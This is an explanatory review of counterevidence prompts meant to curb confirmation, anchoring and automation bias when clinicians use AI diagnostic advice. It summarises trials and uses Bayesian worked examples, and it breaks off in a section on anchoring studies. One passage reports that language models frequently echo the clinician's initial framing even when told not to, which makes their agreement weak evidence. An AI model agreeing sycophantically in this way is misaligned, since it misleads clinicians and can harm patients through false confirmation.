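# Counterevidence prompts against confirmation bias in AI-assisted diagnosis

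## What is a counterevidence prompt, and which errors is it meant to prevent?

A counterevidence prompt is a question for a clinician who has just received an AI recommendation, meaning a diagnosis or ranked list of diagnoses that an AI system offers for a particular patient. The question is what finding, test result or alternative diagnosis would weaken that recommendation. Its purpose is to stop the recommendation from settling the case too early, and to stop the clinician from counting the AI's agreement as a second, independent opinion. ("Prompt" here means the question the clinician reads, not the text a user types into a language model.)

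Suppose a family doctor sees a 61-year-old woman who has had constipation and cramps for two months. The AI system in the practice software lists irritable bowel syndrome first, which was also the doctor's first thought. With the next patient waiting, the doctor is about to accept it when the screen shows the question, "What finding would make this less likely, and have you looked for it?" Weight loss, blood in the stool or anaemia would each make it less likely, because each raises the suspicion of bowel cancer. Of these, the doctor has asked only about blood.

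A counterevidence prompt asks what findings would count against a diagnosis and whether anyone has checked for them, and the second part matters as much as the first. Most doctors could name the warning signs of bowel cancer from memory, but that doesn't help the patient if nobody checks for them. No randomised trial seems to have tested exactly this prompt with clinicians using an AI system, so most of the evidence on it comes from related methods.

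### Warnings, confidence scores and explanations

Designers of clinical software already have several ways of making users think twice, and the prompt is easy to confuse with them.

The simplest prompt is a general warning that AI can err. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition*, Vicente and Matute (2026) told lay volunteers that AI systems "are not infallible, they can also be biased", then had them sort tissue images for a fictitious disease with help from a simulated AI. In one experiment, the warned volunteers made fewer errors on the images that the AI always got wrong. When the researchers repeated the test, the difference was not significant. While the AI was advising them, warned volunteers erred on 32% of those images and unwarned volunteers on 35%, compared with 4% for people working without the AI. Because such a warning applies equally to every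 case, it gives the reader no particular reason to pause over any one of them.

A confidence score is specific to the case, but it measures the system's certainty and doesn't identify any finding in the patient. High scores also make clinicians more likely to accept a prediction. In *Enhancing Clinician Trust in AI Diagnostics* (2025), clinicians overrode only 1.7% of predictions with scores of 90 to 99%. This is good if such predictions are nearly always right, but when one is wrong, the high score makes the error harder to catch.

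An explanation of why the AI chose its answer, such as a heat map over a skin lesion or a list of the symptoms that counted most, comes closer to a counterevidence prompt because it presents evidence. But it gives only reasons in favour of that answer. *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues, 2024) describes earlier work in which people deciding whether to admit or discharge cancer patients with COVID-19 used AI explanations to justify what they had already decided, and kept their view when the explanations went against it. The systematic review *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians’ Trust in AI* (2024) covers studies whose authors warn that badly used explanations can produce too much trust or too little. Even a better explanation could cite only what went into the system, so it would leave out a symptom that nobody asked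 about.

A system could also write a counter-explanation, which gives reasons why its own recommendation might be wrong. With a counterevidence prompt, clinicians look for those reasons themselves instead of judging ones the system has found.

### The four errors

**Anchoring** is giving too much weight to the first value or suggestion received and adjusting too little away from it. A pathologist who would have put the share of tumour cells on a slide at 40% sees an AI estimate of 60% and settles on 55%, though the slide is the same. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, describe a standard measure of this pull, the weight of advice:

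$$w = \frac{F - I}{A - I}$$

Here $I$ is the clinician's initial estimate, $A$ the advice and $F$ the final estimate. A value of 0 means the clinician ignored the advice, and 1 means they adopted it fully. The pathologist above scores 15/20, or 0.75. According to the same paper, moving about halfway towards advice is generally rational when the advice is well intentioned and independent. The pathologists in that study gave the AI's figure nearly as much weight as their own, so it influenced them, but whether this shows bias depends on how good the advice was.

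**Confirmation bias** is the tendency to seek, interpret and weigh evidence in favour of a hypothesis one already holds. For example, a doctor who has settled on irritable bowel syndrome might ask whether stress makes the cramps worse but never ask about weight loss. *What's the Difference?* (2026), drawing on a review by Nickerson, adds that people also recall evidence selectively, mostly without intending to.

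Anchoring and confirmation bias are easy to confuse because they can lead to the same wrong diagnosis. Martínez and Martínez (2026), in *Distinguishing anchoring from confirmation bias in diagnostic vignette studies*, separate them by when they act. Anchoring is giving too much weight to the first cue, even a meaningless one, as when a random number pulls an estimate towards it. Confirmation bias comes later, once there is a hypothesis to confirm. For example, a clinician has to suspect irritable bowel syndrome before they can ask questions that favour that diagnosis.

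An AI recommendation can cause both, because it is an early cue and also names a disease. Martínez and Martínez criticized an experiment in which patients suggested a diagnosis to physicians, but their criticism also applies to AI recommendations. The experimenters had not recorded what the physicians suspected beforehand, so nobody could tell whether the suggestion had shifted a first impression or started a one-sided search. The final diagnosis alone doesn't show which happened, but the tests a clinician orders might indicate a one-sided search if they could all support the suggested disease and none could rule it out.

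Martínez and Martínez argue that anchoring and confirmation bias call for different remedies. For anchoring, they list delaying the final decision, using alternative reference points, or starting with several hypotheses. For confirmation bias, they suggest more laborious methods, such as deliberately looking for disconfirming evidence. A counterevidence prompt belongs with the remedies for confirmation bias. It appears after the recommendation, too late to prevent the first impression, but it may lead the clinician to move further away from that impression.

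**Automation bias** is accepting a machine's output without enough checking. For example, a radiologist correctly reads a scan as normal, then changes the report to match a false AI alert without looking at the image again. Automation bias doesn't depend on the clinician already agreeing with the machine, whereas a clinician with confirmation bias may well reject output that contradicts her. Researchers call the radiologist's mistake a commission error. An omission error occurs when a clinician misses something because the system failed to flag it. A prompt that appears only with positive recommendations doesn't address omission errors, so the software would also have to show one when it finds nothing.

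**False confirmation** is treating an AI's agreement as independent support when the AI is wrong or has merely repeated the clinician's own framing. For example, a doctor types that a young man's chest pain is probably muscular, the model agrees, and the doctor sends him home believing that two opinions back the diagnosis. In *AI and XAI Second Opinion*, Rosenbacke, Melhus and colleagues (2024) apply the term to cases where an AI system endorses a wrong human decision, and consider such errors extremely hard to detect. This is because agreement, unlike disagreement, gives the clinician nothing to resolve.

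Language models are particularly prone to echoing the clinician. In *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026), models frequently anchored on the clinician's initial input even when explicitly told not to. This makes their agreement weaker evidence. If a hypothetical AI system agrees with 90% of a clinician's right diagnoses and 20% of the wrong ones, its agreement multiplies the odds that a diagnosis is right by 4.5, raising an even chance to about 82%. If the system leans on what the clinician typed and so agrees with 80% of the wrong diagnoses as well, the same message on the screen multiplies the odds by only 1.125, raising an even chance to about 53%.

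A decision aid's agreement may also lead a physician to stop considering other diagnoses, even when the aid isn't repeating the physician's own view. In *Influences of early diagnostic suggestions on clinical reasoning*, Kourtidis, Nurek and colleagues (2022) gave British family physicians written cases with a list of possible diagnoses from a decision aid. Physicians whose own first diagnosis was on the list changed it 9.4% of the time. In a separate sample of physicians, for whom the researchers removed that diagnosis from the list, the figure was 18.9%.

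### Over-reliance and under-reliance

Those four terms describe how a judgement goes wrong. Over-reliance (following wrong AI advice) and under-reliance (rejecting correct AI advice) describe the result.

Over-reliance is hard to count because a clinician and an AI can make the same mistake independently. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (2026), physicians who could see a wrong AI suggestion gave a matching diagnosis in 29 of 51 cases. When the AI's output was hidden, physicians still matched its wrong suggestion in 19 of 47 cases. The difference was not statistically significant. A study that attributed every shared error to the AI would have considerably overstated its influence.

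A better method is to record the clinician's answer before the advice and again with it. Wies, Hauser and Brinker (2024), in *Reply to: False conflict and false confirmation errors*, did this for 109 clinicians who had to tell melanomas from harmless moles, first alone and later with an AI system that explained its answers. Rosenbacke and two co-authors had proposed counting three kinds of error in such data. Wies and colleagues replied that the correct outcomes belong in the count as well, which gives eight possibilities:

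| First answer | AI's answer | Clinician kept first answer | Clinician changed answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 795, right | 58, wrong |
| Right | Wrong | 82, right | 64, wrong (over-reliance) |
| Wrong | Right | 160, wrong (under-reliance) | 199, right |
| Wrong | Wrong | 131, wrong (false confirmation) | 19, right |

At least two weeks separated the readings, so clinicians may have made some of these changes simply because they had second thoughts. In 58 cases, a clinician dropped a correct answer that matched the AI's. These changes look like second thoughts too, although Wies and colleagues suggest that unrealistic explanations might have caused them.

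The table shows why a safeguard should be judged on both kinds of failure. A prompt that made everyone keep their first answer would have prevented the 64 errors of over-reliance, but it would also have prevented 199 corrections and left all 131 false confirmations in place.

A counterevidence prompt also applies to cases where the clinician and the AI agree, but it can lead clinicians to abandon correct diagnoses as well as wrong ones. In this set of cases, clinicians ended on the AI's answer 1,189 times, and that answer was right 994 times and wrong 195 times. To do more good than harm on similar cases, the prompt would have to make clinicians drop a wrong recommendation more than five times as readily as a right one. This ratio depends on the AI's accuracy and its users' habits. It also weights all errors equally, although a missed melanoma and a needless biopsy are not equally harmful.

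Clinicians vary widely in how readily they accept AI advice. Küper, Lodde and colleagues (2025), in *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, tested 223 dermatologists on images of skin lesions. When the dermatologists were wrong and the AI was right, they switched to the AI's answer only 10% of the time. When they were right and the AI was wrong, they kept their own answer 86% of the time. In a pilot by Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses (2026), *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, the 68 participants, 59 of them nurses, accepted half of the incorrect recommendations and rejected about 16% of the correct ones. A prompt that raises doubt about the AI's advice might well have helped the nurses, but it could have made the dermatologists' decisions worse,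 because they were already ignoring most of the advice that would have corrected their errors.

### Three claims to test

The case for the prompt is a chain of three claims, and any of them could fail while the others hold.

1. The prompt makes clinicians find contrary evidence that they would otherwise have missed.
2. Finding that evidence changes their decisions.
3. The changes are, on balance, for the better.

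To test whether the prompt helps clinicians find more contrary evidence, studies should record the questions they then ask and the tests they order, and whether any of these could have counted against the recommendation. The written response to the prompt is not enough, because a doctor can type "weight loss" into a box without learning anything about the patient.

Finding counterevidence may change nothing, because a determined reader can explain away almost any single result. A doctor's confidence can also change without changing the decision. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* (2026), radiology residents read mammograms and then reassessed them with AI output. Their confidence changed in 19.2% of readings, but the category they assigned on the standard breast-imaging scale changed in only 9.7%. No group reread the images unaided,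 so the AI may not account for all of either change. A prompt that made doctors less confident but didn't change their diagnoses or the tests they ordered would do little for patients.

Researchers can tell whether the changes are improvements only by using cases whose true diagnosis is known, including some where the AI is right. If the AI were wrong in every case, anything that made clinicians doubt it would seem to help.

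Measuring only final accuracy can leave it unclear why a method works. Three studies found that physicians diagnosed more accurately when they saw a list of possible diagnoses before testing their own ideas. Kourtidis and colleagues then ran three experiments to find out why, measuring physicians' certainty, their requests for information, how they rated each item and whether they changed their diagnosis. They found no clear and consistent effect of the list on any of these measures, though they note that their shorter, less realistic cases may be the reason. The method therefore has a record of improving diagnosis but no confirmed explanation, which makes it hard to predict what will happen when someone changes the wording, timing or source of the suggestion.

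## How does an AI recommendation lead a clinician to a wrong diagnosis?

When an AI system suggests the wrong disease, the harm depends on what the clinician already thought. A clinician who had the right diagnosis may abandon it. One who had no firm idea may accept the AI's answer because it is the only one available, and one who had already made the same mistake may stop looking for other diagnoses.

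### Deliberate errors in a chatbot's advice

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., *NEJM AI*) describes a randomised trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan, run between June and August 2025. All the physicians had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to write prompts for them and how to evaluate their output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written patient cases, and could choose to consult suggestions from ChatGPT-4o as well as conventional reference works. Half of them saw the model's suggestions unaltered. For the other half, the researchers inserted errors into the suggestions for three of the six cases.

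Three physicians graded the answers without knowing which advice each participant had received. They gave credit for the list of possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps. The group with sound advice scored 84.9% on average and the group with flawed advice 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). Physicians with sound advice put the right diagnosis first in 90.5% of cases, compared with 76.1% for those with flawed advice, an adjusted difference of 18.3 percentage points.

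These averages understate the effect of a wrong suggestion on the physicians who read it. Half of the suggestions in the flawed group were sound, and according to NEJM Clinician only about 70% of the participants in each group consulted ChatGPT. If the whole unadjusted gap of 14.4 points in first-choice diagnoses came from physicians who read the advice on the altered cases, their scores on those cases would have been about 41 points lower (14.4 divided by 0.5 and again by 0.7), though this is a rough estimate.

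However, the trial had no group that worked without AI. Some physicians may not have been able to diagnose a given case alone. They would have been right with good advice and wrong with bad advice, without giving up a correct diagnosis. The gap therefore combines the harm from bad advice with the benefit of good advice.

In a reply to the trial, Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu argued that it showed the ordinary effect of wrong information, not a bias specific to machines. A physician who receives a wrong potassium result from the laboratory will also make mistakes, and nobody would call this "laboratory bias". To show that the AI source mattered, the researchers would have needed another group that received the same wrong suggestions presented as a colleague's opinion. *What's the Difference?* cites a roughly similar experiment, in which people who heeded advice used it similarly whether it was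 labeled as coming from AI or from peers. This fits the objection, but doesn't establish whether physicians would treat a chatbot's advice the same way.

The right remedy depends on why physicians follow wrong AI advice. If they trust machines too much, reminding them that machines err might help. If wrong information misleads them whatever its source, they need a way to find out when a specific piece of information is wrong, because general distrust would also lead them to reject correct advice. A counterevidence prompt addresses this second problem, and it would make as much sense after a colleague's suggestion or a referral letter. But it can work only if something in the case contradicts the suggestion, or if the clinician can order a test that might.

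Physicians in both groups of the trial earned credit for listing evidence against a diagnosis, but the wrong suggestions still lowered their scores. This suggests that a box for contrary evidence won't remove the problem by itself. It doesn't show that listing such evidence is useless, because every physician had the same incentive to do it. A later trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tested a different safeguard with 72 physicians.

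### Contrary evidence that physicians saw and didn't use

Finding contrary evidence helps only if clinicians use it. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, tested this with decisions about treatment. For the first of two experiments, they recruited 120 physicians online and kept the 105 who passed two attention checks. Each physician saw 60 fictitious patients with the same invented disease and decided whether to give each one a drug still under development. According to the instructions, an AI system had classified each patient as having high or low sensitivity to the drug. The physician saw this label before each decision and learned immediately afterwards whether the patient had recovered.

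The labels were worthless. Whatever the label, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it. The researchers defined the drug's true effectiveness as the difference between these two rates:

$$\Delta P = P(\text{recovery} \mid \text{drug}) - P(\text{recovery} \mid \text{no drug})$$

This gives 0.5, or 50 on the 0-to-100 scale the physicians used to rate the drug at the end. In a second experiment with 118 other physicians, 70% of patients recovered whether or not they took the drug, so the correct rating was 0.

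| | Experiment 1, "high" | Experiment 1, "low" | Experiment 2, "high" | Experiment 2, "low" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients who got the drug | 89% | 56% | 78% | 37% |
| Physicians' average rating | 69.5 | 51 | 67.6 | 47.2 |
| Correct rating | 50 | 50 | 0 | 0 |

In both experiments, physicians gave the drug far more often to patients with the "high" label and thought it worked better for them. In the second experiment, they also believed that a useless drug worked.

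The physicians' own choices helped to hide the error. In the first experiment, the average physician treated about 27 of the 30 "high" patients and about 17 of the 30 "low" ones. At the recovery rates the researchers had set, about 19 of the "high" patients and about 14 of the "low" ones would recover. A physician who only counted recoveries would conclude that the AI had been right, although the difference arose entirely because more "high" patients had received the drug. To discover the mistake, the physician had to compare treated "high" patients with treated "low" patients. This form of confirmation bias is hard to notice because acting on the recommendation produces evidence that seems to support it.

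Physicians in the second experiment had enough information for a fair comparison, at least for the "low" patients. On average, they treated about 11 of these patients and left about 19 untreated, and both groups had the same chance of recovery. The physicians still rated the drug at 47 out of 100 for them.

All of the contrary evidence had been on the screen, so a physician who was asked "Have you looked for it?" could truthfully have said yes. But the physicians had failed to make the right comparison. A useful question would have had to specify that comparison: "Among patients who got the drug, do those with the 'low' label recover less often?"

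Several features of this study limit how far its result generalises. No individual patient contradicted the AI's label, and the error appeared only in rates across dozens of patients. In diagnosis, a single finding can sometimes rule out a disease, and clinicians may notice it more readily. The physicians also had no medical history or test results, and they could test the labels properly only by withholding the drug from patients they expected to benefit. The study relied on the participants' own word and the recruitment platform's filter to establish that they were physicians. No group worked without labels or with labels from a human expert, so the objection of Zwaan and colleagues applies here too: the physicians might have believed anyone's classification.

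In the first experiment, Vinas and colleagues also asked the physicians how reliable they thought the AI was and how they felt about AI in general. Neither answer predicted how often they gave the drug, so it may be hard to identify the clinicians who most need a safeguard by asking how much they trust AI.

### Why experienced physicians resisted wrong advice about skin disease

Physicians seemed much harder to mislead in a study that *Nature Medicine* published in August 2026. In the preprint, *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested 623 laypeople and 153 primary care physicians on photographs of skin. The laypeople had to tell melanomas from harmless moles, and AI advice raised their accuracy from 69.7% to 75.8%. But when the AI was wrong, their accuracy fell by 14.6 points if they saw only the AI's prediction and its confidence, and by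 21.1 points if a language model also explained the prediction.

The physicians had the harder task of naming the disease without a list of options. Wrong predictions changed their accuracy by about 2 points at most. Since the two tasks differed so much, the researchers also gave the physicians' task to 320 medical students, who relied on the AI more than the physicians did.

Xu's explanation, quoted by Zewe in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, is that a clinician "already has a diagnosis in mind" and checks the AI against their training, whereas a layperson uses the AI's explanation to form an opinion. This is plausible, but without AI, the physicians in this study put the right disease first only 11.5% of the time. Few of them had a correct answer to lose when the AI was wrong, so their accuracy could not have fallen much, and the small change is weak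 evidence that physicians resist bad advice. Some may well have swapped one wrong diagnosis for another, which wouldn't change their accuracy.

The comparison with students has a similar weakness. Xu and colleagues called participants "deferential" if they gave correct final answers only for images on which the AI was also correct. After adjustment, the share of deferential participants was about 7 percentage points higher among students than among physicians. But a participant who couldn't recognise the diseases that the AI got wrong would count as deferential even if they ignored the AI. For the same reason, it isn't surprising that deferential participants were less accurate before they saw any advice. Experience probably protects physicians, but this measure partly reflects how much participants know about skin disease.

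The researchers also varied when participants saw the AI's prediction. Some made a diagnosis, then saw the prediction and answered again. Others saw the prediction from the start, then reconsidered the image with it hidden. Among physicians, showing the prediction first increased the share of deferential participants. The largest increase, 19 percentage points, occurred with a language model's explanation. That is a difference of about four people, since the 153 physicians were spread over eight combinations of explanation and order. Final accuracy was similar in either order.

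The researchers wrote in the preprint's abstract that seeing the AI's output first led to worse outcomes when the AI was wrong. In the published abstract, listed in Stanford University's *All Publications*, they claimed only that this order "may lead to stronger anchoring bias". The cautious version fits the data better. Xu nevertheless described particularly strong deference among physicians who saw a language model's explanation first, in an interview for Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*.

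Wrong advice lowered accuracy considerably among the physicians in Pakistan and hardly at all among those in the skin study, but much of this difference comes from what each study compared. In Pakistan, Qazi and colleagues compared physicians who received partly wrong advice with physicians who received correct advice. In the skin study, Xu and colleagues compared physicians' performance on the same task with and without AI. AI raised their accuracy by 21.5 points overall, and almost all of this gain must have come from cases where its predictions were correct. Comparing correct with wrong advice would therefore have shown a large gap in the skin study too, even after accounting for the AI's errors being on harder images.

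The physicians in Pakistan probably also had more accuracy to lose. With sound advice, they ranked the right diagnosis first nine times out of ten, and many could presumably have diagnosed at least some of the cases alone. Qazi and colleagues deliberately put errors in the suggestions, while the skin model made its own mistakes, often on images with atypical features that might have made a physician cautious. The physicians in Pakistan could also read the advice before forming a view, whereas some of those in the skin study had to commit to a diagnosis before seeing it. Neither study varied these conditions enough to show which mattered most.

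### How often clinicians drop a correct answer

The clearest evidence of harm is a clinician giving up a correct answer after seeing wrong advice. Rosbach and colleagues counted these cases among 28 pathology experts, who estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI's estimate in view. The experts abandoned a correct estimate for a wrong one at a rate of about 7%, which the researchers took as their measure of automation bias. Earlier research in other medical fields had found rates of 6 to 11%. The researchers measured anchoring separately, with a statistical model that estimated how much the AI's figure and the expert's own first figure each contributed to the final one.

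The 7% rate of automation bias is compatible with the same experts giving the AI's figure nearly as much weight as their own, because the rate counts only shifts that turn a right answer into a wrong one. Anchoring includes every shift towards the AI's figure, however small, even if the estimate stays acceptable or improves. An expert could therefore be strongly influenced by the AI but rarely led into an error, as long as the AI was usually close to the truth.

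Half of the images had a time limit. Under time pressure, the experts relied more on the AI and made larger mistakes, though they didn't abandon correct estimates more often. More experienced experts relied on the AI less, as did those who had been more confident when working alone. But experts who felt confident while using the AI relied on it more. Some of a clinician's confidence when accepting a recommendation may come from the AI, so that confidence may be a poor guide to whether they have checked the recommendation.

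A mammography study by Pesapane and colleagues in *European Radiology*, described in AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists*, produced much higher figures. Six breast radiologists read 200 examinations in three phases: alone, with AI, and with AI plus heat maps of the areas that most influenced it. Without telling the radiologists, the researchers changed 30% of the AI's recommendations by one category on the standard breast-imaging scale. In half of these altered cases, the radiologists saw the AI's advice before deciding, and they followed the wrong advice 36.1% of the time. In the other half, they read the images first, and 33.9% of the time they changed a correct reading to match the AI.

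Pesapane and colleagues called the 36.1% automation bias and the 33.9% anchoring. The second label is confusing, because anchoring would make a radiologist who has already read the images keep their own reading. For that figure, the researchers counted the same kind of event that Rosbach and colleagues called automation bias. The 36.1%, measured when the advice came first, is harder to interpret, because a radiologist who agreed with the wrong advice might have made the same mistake alone.

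Part of the gap between 7% and 34% probably comes from the alterations, since a change of one category is easy to believe and readers often disagree by that much anyway. The researchers also used an error rate far above that of a working system, and half of the examinations showed cancer, far more than in a screening clinic. They presented the results as a demonstration that the bias exists and can change, not as an estimate of how common it is in screening.

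Whether the radiologists saw the AI's advice before or after reading the images made little difference. They followed wrong advice in 65 of 180 cases when they saw it first, and changed their minds because of it in 61 of 180 when they saw it second. The authors still recommend that radiologists read the images unaided and record their impression before they see the AI's output. This lets anyone see what the AI changed, but on these figures, recording a first impression didn't stop radiologists from abandoning it.

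Heat maps cut both rates roughly in half, to 17.8% and 17.2%. This suggests that an explanation can also give reasons to doubt the AI's answer, as when a heat map highlights tissue that the radiologist can see is normal. But the drop may have other causes. The radiologists saw the heat maps in the last of the three phases, after reading the same images twice. And if the researchers altered only the category and kept the original heat map, the two might not have matched, which would have exposed errors that a real system's heat map would not.

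An earlier experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, summarised in the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, suggests how a good record can make a later error more damaging. Twenty-seven radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI system. The first 10 suggestions were correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Even very experienced readers, who rated 82.3% correctly when the suggestion was right, managed less than half (45.5%) when it was wrong. These gaps don't measure harm alone, because they include the benefit of good advice. The experiment also can't isolate the effect of the accurate start, because no group saw the errors without it.

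### When the AI agrees with a wrong diagnosis

None of these counts includes clinicians who were wrong from the start and whose diagnosis the AI agreed with. *What's the Difference?* summarises an experiment by Bashkirova and Krpan on how agreement affects trust. Mental-health professionals and students read a vignette, made a preliminary diagnosis, and then received a mock AI recommendation about triage (how urgently a patient needs care, and from whom). They rated the recommendation as more trustworthy, and accepted it more often, when it matched their own diagnosis.

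This is what one would expect of someone with confirmation bias, but it's also what one would expect of someone reasoning well. Suppose that only two diagnoses are possible, that a clinician is right with probability $p$ and an AI with probability $q$, and that they make their mistakes independently. When they agree, the probability that both are right is:

$$\frac{pq}{pq + (1-p)(1-q)}$$

With $p = 0.7$ and $q = 0.8$, a diagnosis that the clinician and the AI agree on is right about 90% of the time. When they disagree, the AI is right only about 63% of the time, so a clinician should find an agreeing recommendation more believable. But the 90% figure assumes that their errors are independent, so it is a mistake to rely on it when they aren't, for instance because the same misleading symptom has fooled both of them.

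People also seem to respond differently when an AI agrees with them than when it disagrees. In *What's the Difference?*, 81 laypeople chose a diagnosis for written cases, then heard a recorded AI recommendation. They changed their diagnosis in 45.7% of trials when the AI contradicted them and in 1.2% when it agreed. Agreement made them more confident, but disagreement barely reduced their confidence. They also decided faster after agreement. The researchers didn't score any answer as correct, so the experiment can't show how many of these quick, confident decisions were mistakes.

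There is some evidence of the same problem among specialists. In *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right*, the earlier pathology study by Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues, an AI estimate that matched a pathologist's wrong estimate reinforced the mistake. Unexpectedly, time pressure weakened this effect.

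## Why should asking for contrary evidence correct a judgement?

A clinician who checks an AI recommendation against the patient will usually find something that fits, even when the recommendation is wrong, because different diseases share many symptoms. The case for a counterevidence prompt is that probability theory requires comparing the suggested diagnosis with its rivals, and experiments suggest that people tend to neglect this comparison unless asked to make it.

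### A finding that fits both diagnoses supports neither

Bayes' rule is the formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence. For comparing two diagnoses, it is simplest in terms of odds:

$$\frac{P(D \mid F)}{P(A \mid F)} = \frac{P(F \mid D)}{P(F \mid A)} \times \frac{P(D)}{P(A)}$$

Here $D$ is the suggested diagnosis, $A$ a named alternative and $F$ a finding. The fraction on the far right is the odds of $D$ against $A$ before the clinician knows about the finding, and the fraction on the left is the odds afterwards. The fraction between them is the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the finding if $D$ is true divided by its probability if $A$ is true. A ratio above 1 raises the odds of $D$, a ratio below 1 lowers them, and a ratio of exactly 1 leaves them unchanged.

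Suppose an AI system suggests influenza for a patient with a cough. The doctor thinks Covid-19 is the only serious alternative and considers the two equally likely. Suppose also that 80% of patients with influenza cough. (All the percentages in this example are invented.) What the cough shows depends on how common it is in Covid-19:

| Covid-19 patients who cough | Likelihood ratio | Probability of influenza, given the cough |
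|---|---|---|
| 40% | 2 | 67% |
| 80% | 1 | 50% |
| 96% | 0.83 | 45% |

The cough fits influenza equally well in all three rows, but it supports influenza only in the first. In the last row, it is evidence against influenza, even though cough is a typical symptom of the disease.

The usual mistake is to ask only how well a finding fits the favoured diagnosis, the top of the likelihood ratio, and to ignore how well it fits the alternative, the bottom. Adding more findings doesn't help if the clinician treats them all this way. Fever, cough and aching muscles all fit influenza, but if all three are just as common in Covid-19, they don't change the odds of one against the other.

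A counterevidence prompt asks for a finding with a likelihood ratio well below 1. If 5% of influenza patients and 50% of Covid-19 patients lose their sense of smell, the ratio for influenza is 0.1, and finding this symptom would lower the probability of influenza from 50% to 9%. Its absence would raise the probability to 66%, because 95% of influenza patients keep their sense of smell but only 50% of Covid-19 patients do. A doctor who looks for contrary evidence and finds none therefore has good reason to trust the recommendation more, but only if the doctor has asked the patient about the symptom.

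The calculation compares only the diagnoses that the doctor has thought of. If the patient has neither influenza nor Covid-19, a finding can favour influenza over Covid-19 even though both diagnoses are wrong. This is a reason for the prompt to ask about alternative diagnoses as well as findings.

### What people do with reasons against their own answer

Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980), in *Reasons for Confidence*, investigated why people are surer of their answers than they should be. They gave volunteers general-knowledge questions with two possible answers, such as whether the Sabines belonged to ancient India or ancient Rome. For the first ten questions, the volunteers chose an answer and estimated the probability that it was right. For the next ten, they first wrote down every reason they could find for and against each answer, and rated the strength of each reason.

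On the ordinary questions, the 68 volunteers in the analysis were 72.0% confident on average but right only 62.9% of the time. When they listed reasons first, their confidence was 69.7% and their accuracy 66.9%, so the gap shrank from about 9 points to 3. The improvement in accuracy alone was not statistically significant. Most of the remaining overconfidence was in answers they had rated at least 90% certain. In medicine, such judgements may be the hardest to change. Kourtidis and colleagues found that the more certain physicians were of their first diagnosis, the less often they changed it.

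In a second experiment with 200 volunteers, Koriat and colleagues tested which reasons mattered. The volunteers now chose an answer first, then wrote down one reason for it, one reason against it, or one of each. The researchers measured calibration, which is how closely people's stated confidence matches how often they are right. A score of 0 is perfect.

| Reason requested | Score on ordinary questions | Score when giving reasons |
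|---|---|---|
| One for the chosen answer | 0.020 | 0.018 |
| One against the chosen answer | 0.015 | 0.009 |
| One of each | 0.012 | 0.006 |

Only the request for a contrary reason produced a statistically significant improvement. Koriat and colleagues inferred that people think of supporting reasons without being asked, so requesting one adds nothing. This is plausible, but the experiment is weaker evidence that contrary reasons work better alone than alongside supporting ones, because the score fell by 0.006 both in the group asked for only a contrary reason and in the group asked for one of each. Another 44 volunteers, who gave a reason for each answer before choosing, didn't improve either. The researchers found that the contrary reasons from the "one of each" group often only qualified the supporting ones.

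Many people found it hard to argue against themselves. Of the 66 volunteers who had to give a reason against their own judgement, 11 wrote only or mostly reasons that supported it. The researchers left these 11 people out of the main analysis, but including them didn't change the conclusion.

The data from the first experiment show a more serious problem. The stronger the volunteers' first reason for their chosen answer, the more confident they were (correlation 0.66), but the strength of their first reason against it had almost no relation to their confidence (−0.02). Koriat and colleagues suggest that having to give contrary reasons lowers people's confidence in general, but that people still rely on the supporting reasons to decide which answers deserve more confidence. This is much like the mistake of looking only at the numerator of the likelihood ratio.

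Overconfident people become better calibrated if they are a little less sure of everything, but this wouldn't help a clinician tell wrong recommendations from right ones.

In two experiments, Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984), in *Considering the opposite*, found that leading people to consider the opposite possibility reduced bias more than telling them to be as fair and unbiased as possible. One experiment concerned how people judge new evidence on social issues, and the other how they test their impressions of someone's personality. Lord and colleagues either told people to consider the opposite or gave them materials that made the opposite possibility more noticeable.

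Lord and colleagues describe the instruction to be fair as the more "demand-laden" of the two, meaning that it put more pressure on people to respond as the researchers wanted. Considering the opposite is therefore unlikely to have worked better only because people were trying to please the researchers. A more likely explanation is that biased people often believe they are already being fair, so they don't know what to change, whereas "consider the opposite" gives them something specific to do. Of the early psychology experiments, these experiments come closest to confirmation bias in diagnosis, because they are about how people test a belief and judge new evidence about it.

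### Arguing against a suggested price

Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer (2000), in *Overcoming the Inevitable Anchoring Effect*, tested the same idea on anchoring, with professionals who were at work and didn't know they were in an experiment. An experimenter took a dented ten-year-old Opel to 60 car mechanics and dealers, supposedly to find out whether it was worth repairing. He told half of the experts that he thought it should sell for 2,800 German marks, and the other half 5,000. Each expert said whether this price was too high or too low. He then told half of all the experts that a friend thought the price was too high (if it was 5,000) or too low (if it was 2,800), and asked them for arguments against the price. Finally, all the experts estimated the car's value.

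| Suggested price | Average estimate without the question | Average estimate after the question |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 marks | 3,563 | 3,130 |
| 2,800 marks | 2,520 | 2,783 |
| Difference | 1,043 | 347 |

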